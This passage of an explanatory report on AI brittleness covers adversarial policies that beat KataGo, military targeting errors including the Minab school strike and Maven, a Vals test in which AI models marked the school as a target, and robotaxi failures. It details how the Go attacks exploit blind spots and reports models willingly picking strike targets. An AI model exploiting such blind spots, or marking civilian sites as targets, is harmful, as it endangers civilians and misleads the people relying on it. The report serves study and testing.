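Other methods change the network itself. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adjusts a few of the network's numbers during use so that its answers to the current inputs become more confident. This reduced errors on corrupted pictures without needing the correct answers. But a network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so this process can reinforce a mistake. The adjusted network is also no longer exactly the one that engineers tested.

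Building in causal models is closer to a proposal than an established remedy. Richens and Everitt proved that a sufficiently robust system must have learned a causal model, but they did not prove that trying to build one in will make a system robust. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets when most of the network was frozen. In a single test on photographs from PACS, when the team trained the whole network, their method scored 95.0 per cent and ordinary training scored 95.1.

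A clearer test of explicit rules, in the game of Go, showed what a rule can fix and how an opponent gets around it.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

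Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not read the network's weights. It soon learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The program won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

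The team then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, and the rule hardly affected KataGo's normal strength. Combining the network with an explicit rule had eliminated a fault that engineers could describe.

The team repeated the attack against the protected version and found a different fault. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attacker forms a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then surrounds that ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger, and it loses the ring and with it the game.

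The ring attack won all 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often fell only one move before the capture, too late for any alarm based on confidence to help.

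The attacker is a poor player and loses to amateurs. Training it took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, but a person can use its strategy without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start of his own. Many experts had thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him. The two opponents were different versions of KataGo, but average strength was clearly a poor guide to how badly the system could play in the worst case.

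### Three defences and new attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, David Wu, who had already begun starting 0.08 per cent, and later a few tenths of a per cent, of its practice games from positions with rings. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program that replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly.

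The defences that had KataGo practise against particular attacks worked well against those attacks. The table shows what happened when the team trained new attackers.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
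| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so the attacker can rescue a group that had seemed lost.

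The defences had some effect. The separate attacker almost stopped winning against the nine-round version when KataGo searched more, and the last attacker in the series needed 26 per cent as much computation as its target. Finding attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a way to find attacks with less computation might allow a much better defence. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a program while opponents are still learning to exploit it, but they did not test this.

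Defences for image classifiers have a similar record. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a re-test of more than 50 defended models with stronger attacks. In all but one case, robustness was lower than the developers had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points.

### A missing concept or a rare gap

Wu offered an explanation for the ring in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack. He thinks the network counts liberties by passing numbers from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own to the north, it passes a count of four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group in danger appears safe. A correct method would need to track which liberties it had already counted.

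Wu estimates that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even if KataGo lost every such game, handling the rings perfectly would raise its overall win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training on ordinary games therefore rewards the harder method very little. But an opponent who can steer the game towards a ring can create this rare situation in every game.

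Wu put his confidence in the general idea at over 70 per cent, but writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he said of his explanation, "Definitely it's not proven!" He had found that KataGo's mistake usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring and left the rest of the fight much the same. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one stone and found that a few units deep in the network responded differently. Training against the attack changed the same units. These findings fit Wu's account but do not show that the units count liberties.

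The transformer result is evidence against the part of the theory that attributes the weakness to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with its own habits. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu put more weight on the data. Rings have an enormous number of variations, for instance in size and contents, and skill in ordinary fights does not carry over well to them. He explained the gift attack similarly. The rule against repetition hardly ever changes the best move, and when he switched between versions of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

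Tseng and colleagues, by contrast, say that Go programs lack a concept that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples of it. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had practised on some of them still lost to others. If the network had learned the concept, it should have been able to apply it to those other rings.

The two explanations are compatible. Because rings are rare, KataGo did not learn a general method for handling them, and without one, practice on some rings did not protect it against the rest. It is uncertain whether much more practice would eventually produce that method or only make more rings familiar. Wang and colleagues thought that enough practice might at least make attacks impractical to find.

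Changing the architecture alone is unlikely to fix this brittleness. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has released a strong transformer network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues built a transformer that could play at a top human level, but it still lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original ring attacker, which had never trained against it.

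## Military target recognition and decision support

KataGo's attackers could create rare positions only by placing stones on a board that both players could see. An army has many more ways to give an enemy's software unfamiliar inputs. It can paint its vehicles, cover them with nets and branches, build decoys and move at night. Armies already do all this to deceive people, so developers of military software have to expect it.

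Target-recognition software identifies objects such as tanks and missile launchers in images. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as which sites to strike first, for a person who formally decides. Recognition software fails when it misreads an image, but a decision-support system can also fail because of an old database entry, even if it reads every image correctly. This distinction matters for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which some sources blame on old records and others partly on AI.

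### The Air Force missile test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

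The 90 per cent in the article's title was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. If the program attached about 90 per cent confidence to each answer, an operator who required at least 80 per cent confidence would have accepted them all, and three in four would have been wrong.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data, and Cummings agreed in the article, explaining that a program becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images from one sensor or viewpoint and too few from others. The 25 per cent figure is a general's spoken estimate for an early program and is weak evidence of how current systems would score, but suitable training images are still in short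 supply.

### Why armies lack the right pictures

An air force cannot collect pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles on demand, as a driverless-car company can with pedestrians. It may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, because other views were of no use on the battlefield. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. Like the simulators used to train robots, these pictures contain only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to include.

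*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the pictures available to a military research group at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The group had about 50 public pictures of each of 18 types of military vehicle, most of them sharp and with the vehicle in the centre. It also had 289 pictures of vehicles cut from the frames of three publicly available videos from Ukraine. These are closer to what a camera in combat records, and many are blurred or small.

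Alblas and colleagues tested a version of CLIP, without further training, on a few hundred frames from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The task was to identify each vehicle's function, such as armoured personnel carrier, truck or self-propelled artillery. Accuracy was 81 per cent on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The researchers attribute the variation to video quality. They were not trying to build the best possible classifier, and the frames may show the same vehicles repeatedly. Still, accuracy nearly halved between two videos from the same war. The task was also easier than a soldier's, because a soldier must also work out which side a vehicle belongs to, and Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

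*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98 per cent accuracy for a vision-language model that answers detailed questions about military targets in radar images. The training and test images both came from MSTAR, a standard public collection. Radar and video are different problems, so the gap between 98 and 45 per cent does not measure the effect of battlefield conditions. Even so, a buyer can learn little from the higher figure alone.

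Alblas and colleagues were mainly looking for a faster way to discover the conditions in which a classifier fails, a job that engineers currently do by sorting through its mistakes by hand. Their method uses a network like CLIP to turn each test picture $x$ into a list of numbers $e_x$. The vehicle tends to dominate this list, so they subtract the average list for all the pictures $X_c$ of the same class:

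$$r_x = e_x - \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x' \in X_c} e_{x'}$$

The remainder should mostly represent the surroundings. The method groups pictures with similar remainders, and a second model generates a five-word description of what each group has in common. If most pictures in a group described as "snow" are errors, the engineers know to investigate snow as a possible cause.

The method picked out groups of dog pictures to which the team had added artificial disturbances. It grouped pictures of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. Alblas and colleagues had expected less varied surroundings to make the averages less useful. If nearly all the pictures of a howitzer come from one field, the average contains the field as well as the howitzer, and subtracting the average removes both. A shortage of varied pictures therefore makes faults more likely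 and harder to find.

### An enemy who reacts

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), he estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He has practical experience, but his figure is not a measured rate.

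Unlike the blur and fog in most tests, camouflage is chosen by an enemy, who can pick whatever the classifier misses. Miller and colleagues' formula for accuracy after a shift does not cover this case. A 2024 study covered in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) argued that adversaries could easily game commercial AI tools adapted for military use, and that bad data would make civilians more likely to become targets.

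The enemy's equipment also changes during a war. Crews in Ukraine have welded metal cages and whole sheds onto tanks to protect them from drones, and a tank inside a shed looks little like the tanks in older pictures. Developers can collect training pictures of these vehicles only after they appear in the field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that AI weapons use models developed for civilian purposes and warns that they may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

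### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven began as a Pentagon pilot project with technology companies to develop AI that sifts drone and satellite footage. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that military leaders credit it with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike targets. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that the system also used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

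According to the same article, Defense Department data show that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. This figure does not distinguish between the errors the program could make, such as missing a tank, labelling a truck as a tank or labelling an ambulance as a military truck, which have very different consequences. It also does not give the share of alarms that are correct, which depends partly on how rare targets are.

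The figure concerns objects in images, so it would help explain a bad strike only if the strike began with a misidentified object. Most of the published evidence on the Minab strike points to a different kind of error.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other counts range up to at least 168.

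The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media.

Four days after the strike, Brumfiel and Hurt (2026) examined new commercial satellite images for the US broadcaster NPR in *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive*. The images suggested that the missiles hit the school as part of a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex, possibly because of outdated targeting information.

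Later reports support that explanation. US records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database.

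The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Old data had also been a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

Two further checks might have caught the error. One is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that included vetting. The other is a review by teams that specialize in preventing civilian harm, which map the civilians around a site and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that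 nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

Speed added to the problem. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Staff prepared the list beforehand and many people worked on it at once, so this average doesn't show how long they had for each target. But the officials said the demand for such a large opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

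### People, Maven and the missing check

In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", pointing to the stale data people had given Maven. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site.

Bloomberg's September report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, complicates this account. Officials directly involved in the investigation agreed that the underlying intelligence was out of date, but they also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about potential targets, though the officials did not know why the staff expected this. The site entered Maven with its old classification, and Maven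 recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

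The officials' account is compatible with Semafor's, since people can create a bad record and other people can then trust software to catch it. It also suggests why a process with many stages may protect less than it seems to. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of wrong targets, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss only $0.1^3$ of them, or one in 1,000. If all three consult the same old record and look no further, they can all make the same mistake, and the third review adds almost nothing. Each reviewer may also check less carefully if they believe the software or a colleague has already checked.

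After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. So the kind of check some staff had expected was technically possible. Even if Palantir was right that the contract did not require it, those staff may have been relying on a check that did not exist.

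The evidence on AI's role in the Minab school strike remains weak. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, which began in March. In September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The main sources are anonymous, and many later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting rather than independently confirming it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

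On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as unresolved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, says the military delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike.

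The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The mission did not determine the role of AI in the failure. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Better records of how each strike came about would make such disputes easier to settle. When Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in conflicts, asked about US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong or compare them with other strikes.

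### A stale record and a misread image

The record for the Minab site was presumably correct when someone made it. The coordinates stayed the same, but the correct description changed from "military" to "school". This is concept shift, and a system given only the coordinates and the old description cannot detect the error. It could put a school on the target list even if it ranked targets perfectly according to its data.

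A better image classifier would have helped only if somebody had run it on a recent picture of the site and its result had reached the targeting database. The analyst noticed the change but recorded it in a system that was not connected to that database, and a program's finding recorded there would have made no difference either.

Even rare changes matter when the list is long. Suppose, with an invented rate, that one military site in 1,000 turns into something civilian each year and nobody updates the records. After seven years, the age of the imagery that the New York Times reported in this case, the share of wrong records is

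$$1-(1-0.001)^7 \approx 0.7\%$$

In a list of 1,000 targets, that is about seven sites. Their confidence figures would look the same as those of the other 993, because the error is in data that the system assumes is correct.

A misread image is a different fault, in which the program gives the wrong answer even though the picture is current and contains enough information. Updating the database would not fix this fault, but an engineer can look for it by testing the program on recent pictures with known correct answers.

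### Vals's test with recent satellite images

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, asked AI models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. One of its experiments used real satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, when the wall between the school and the military compound was several years old. These trials test how models interpret recent images, since they did not involve an old target record.

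The researchers asked each model to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes. Some requests allowed only three targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. A response counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline. In 32 ordinary trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times, or 69 per cent. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that this was double the rate of any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked it.

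Thirty-two trials are enough to show that Opus 5.5's result was not due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate under these conditions is about 51 to 82 per cent. The scores of zero are less conclusive. If a model marks the school with probability $p$, the chance that it never does so in 32 independent trials is $(1-p)^{32}$. For $p = 0.09$ this is about 5 per cent, so a model that marked the school one time in eleven could still plausibly score zero.

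More trials of the Minab site would narrow these ranges, but the larger limitation is that all 32 trials concern that one site. They measure how consistently a model answers about it, not how often the model mistakes schools for military buildings. Estimating that error rate would require pictures of many schools, some near military bases and some far from them.

OpenAI's models never marked the school in the original test, but this is poor evidence that they could reliably tell it from a military building. A model can also avoid marking the school by declining to mark anything or by choosing other buildings. When the researchers described the task as a game, OpenAI's models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. Opus 5.5 did so 23 times, almost the same as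 before. A change in visual ability is an unlikely explanation for the change in OpenAI's results.

Comparisons over time need similar caution. Opus 4.5, released a year before Opus 5.5, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. A model that marks almost nothing will rarely mark a school, even if it reads satellite images badly. To compare how well the two models distinguish the school from military buildings, a tester would need to know what share of each model's marks fell on each.

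The counts also don't show why Opus 5.5 marked the school. It may have treated everything near the compound as military, as a classifier may use grass to recognise a cow. It may have mistaken the building's shape for barracks. In some trials it may have drawn a loose box around the compound that also covered the school. A perturbation test could help separate these explanations. The tester would show the model the school with the compound edited out, then another school with the compound placed beside it. If the model marked a school only when the compound was present, context would be the likely cause.

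Vals measured whether models would pick targets. It did not measure how accurate their choices were overall, whether they complied with the law of war or how the models would perform inside a military system. The experiment left out legal checks, existing targeting procedures and human oversight, and the researchers had no access to versions of the models made for governments. The experiment also provides no evidence that any of the tested models contributed to the February strike.

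Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the examples in the study very clearly broke its rules. Its spokesperson added that the study tested Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation, and that the company had begun work on more safeguards before the report appeared. According to IBTimes UK, the company also said that today's leading models "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", including where their use is permitted.

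### Fewer civilian deaths, or more targets

The military case for these tools is strongest where people have too much information and too little time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate. Palantir's engineers have demonstrated software that combines several data sources to find out whether civilians are in or next to a building proposed as a target. Some targeting experts propose automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. A school at Minab that had its own website would have been a good candidate for such a check.

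Supporters also argue that hesitation can lead to more deaths. The magazine quotes the retired general David Deptula on a night when restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula asks how many people died as a result. That is a fair question, but nobody can count those deaths, and he assumes the intelligence about Omar was right.

A shortage of specialists strengthens the case for automation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field and says that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that on some military and intelligence tasks, models can now do what only a few highly trained experts could do before. Anthropic presents this as a danger because people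 could misuse these abilities, but the finding also implies that the models have some use in such work.

There is stronger evidence that AI saves time than that it saves lives. Commanders can use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. If they strike more targets, more civilians may die even if the tool lowers the error rate. With invented figures, 300 targets and an error rate of 1 per cent produce three wrong strikes, while a tool that halves the error rate but lets planners attack 1,000 targets produces five. The opening attack on Iran was large enough for this to happen, but nobody can show that it did without a measured error rate before and after Maven.

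Critics doubt that the error rate would fall at all. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative AI is too flawed for targeting because it fabricates outputs and is often only 50 per cent accurate. Accuracy varies too much by task and model for that figure to serve as an error rate for military use. She also objects to treating human oversight as the answer, and this objection is stronger, because a person who has only the system's output may have no way to detect a fabrication.

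IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how these tools could contribute to mistakes such as taking civilian sites for military ones or underestimating how many civilians a strike would harm. Researchers have observed the underlying technical failures in experiments with leading models, but their effect on real operations is a projection. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that technical experts have repeatedly warned that such systems do not suit high-stakes decisions with irreversible harm. This objection does not depend on an exact error rate, because a missile leaves no time for the correction that is usually possible after a mistaken recommendation in a shop or an office.

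Much of the public argument has concerned weapons that act without a person. Anthropic's statement about reliability, for example, covers only fully autonomous weapons. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that such limits set a remarkably low bar and draw attention away from the decision-support tools that companies are already helping to build. Minab supports her argument because, by the available accounts, the school was on the target list even though people kept the formal authority to strike.

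*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes brittleness as a design problem rather than an operator problem. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so the government should require certification before it awards a contract. Certification could have exposed a fault like the one in the Air Force test if the certifiers had images from the new angle. It would have been less likely to prevent the Minab strike, unless it covered the databases that feed Maven and what users believed Maven would check for them.

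## Self-driving cars and medicine

Cummings (2026) uses evidence from public roads in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* because armies rarely publish how their AI fails. US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is engaged. In medicine, researchers can instead run a program on thousands of patient records and compare its answers with what happened to the patients.

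### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first, knocking her into the taxi's path, and then fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

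| Seconds | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 to −5.3 | The taxi predicted that the woman would cross its lane, and sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she did | A person who has left the lane will stay out of it |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider one | Other road users will avoid each other |
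| −2.9 to −2.0 | The Nissan hit her, and the taxi stopped tracking her reliably | A person stays recognisable from one moment to the next |
| −0.78 to −0.25 | She entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead, and it took half a second to order braking | Good sensors ensure a fast reaction |
| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and recorded a side impact | The last tracked positions show what kind of collision it was |
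| 1.83 | After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, it set off for the side of the road | After a collision, leaving the traffic lane reduces risk |
| 5.8 to 8.8 | It registered that a wheel was slipping, slowed down and stopped | |

The taxi's first prediction, that the woman would clear its lane, was correct. But accelerating towards her left it less time to react when she re-entered the lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever they expect the pedestrian to do next. According to the investigators, the taxi could still have avoided hitting her by braking at the moment she re-entered its lane.

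Cummings writes that the taxi "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory, but the timeline points to a narrower fault. The software tracked her for 36 seconds and lost her only after the Nissan hit her, when she began to move in a way that pedestrians normally don't. It then had no way to infer that a person hit by a car a few feet away must still be nearby. In Koopman's timeline, the taxi did not predict its own collision with her until 0.41 seconds before impact, rather than at least seven seconds before, as Cummings writes. At that earlier point, it predicted only that the woman would cross its lane.

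The last movement did more harm. The taxi was moving to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering firm Exponent found had led the taxi to drive on. Its software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own location. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

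Exponent also found no hardware or software failure, so the parts apparently worked as designed. The design did not cover the situation, which some Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical". Koopman recommends a rule against moving until the car has located everyone nearby, which would probably have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. His account is limited because the technical report is heavily redacted and he expects both reports to put Cruise in the best possible light.

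### Cummings's four kinds of crash

Cummings sorts self-driving car crashes reported in California in 2023 into four categories and uses the Cruise collision as the main example of one of them.

| Category | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard for nothing, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The Nissan knocks a pedestrian into the taxi's lane |
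| Missed detections | 10% | The car runs into a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car sees a bicycle but takes a path that its rider cannot avoid |

False detections, the largest category, are also the least certain, because Cummings infers them from crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. Only about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes are of this type, and she treats the self-driving cars' higher share as a sign that they brake for obstacles that don't exist.

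The share of crashes in which a self-driving car is hit from behind can also rise because the car has fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. If a self-driving car were also hit from behind 30 times over that distance but had only 30 other crashes instead of 70, its share would be 50 per cent, even if it never braked for a phantom obstacle. A car that had all 70 of the other crashes would reach the same share only if it were hit from behind 70 times, 40 more than the human drivers. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need the number of such hits per mile and the sensor records from just before each one.

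False braking does happen. Cummings notes that it led US regulators to open an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that shadows or a low sun may be among the causes. But her word "possible" is an important qualification, and the text omits it when it says that the cars brake because "they see a non-existent obstacle". The 50 per cent is better read as an upper limit for 2023.

She adds that developers had anticipated only the two smallest categories and discovered the rest on the road. The Cruise staff's comments support her claim about unexpected actions by others. They also suggest why simulator testing would not have been enough, since nobody simulates an event the team considers absurd.

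### Waymo's recalls

Waymo now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. A recall of its cars is usually a software update, because Waymo owns them all. It must still explain each recall to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filings. The table summarises NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* *25E084* (2025), *26E026* (2026) and *26E035* (2026).

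| Subject and filing date | Vehicles | What the cars did | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out | The software concluded that the car was in the bus's way |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | On faster roads, the software could respond to possible flooding by slowing only |
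| Freeway construction, July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones 13 times in April and May | The software put other hazards first, or did not recognise the zone |

The school-bus fault came from combining two reasonable features. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses, which had not caused this problem before. A software release in August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and should move on. The change was inside the car, not in the buses or the law, because one component began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before.

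Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district told CBS News that it had counted 20 by the start of December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), and its count reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the fix because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo told Reuters that it has had no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

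The dates of the Atlanta cases also cast doubt on whether the August software explains every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) cites six cases that Atlanta's schools had reported since May, while Waymo's first known case of this fault dates from 22 September. Any violation before the August release must have had another cause.

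The flood case shows how hard it can be to classify a failure from the outside. Cummings lists flooded roads under missed detections and notes that lidar, the laser sensor on these cars, cannot measure water depth. But Waymo says the car in the incident that led to the recall detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed, which would make the failure a planning mistake. The empty car was on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Floodwater carried it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

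As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This is quick and doesn't require the cars to handle water any better, but it depends on predicting the flooding correctly. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, after the restrictions had begun, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

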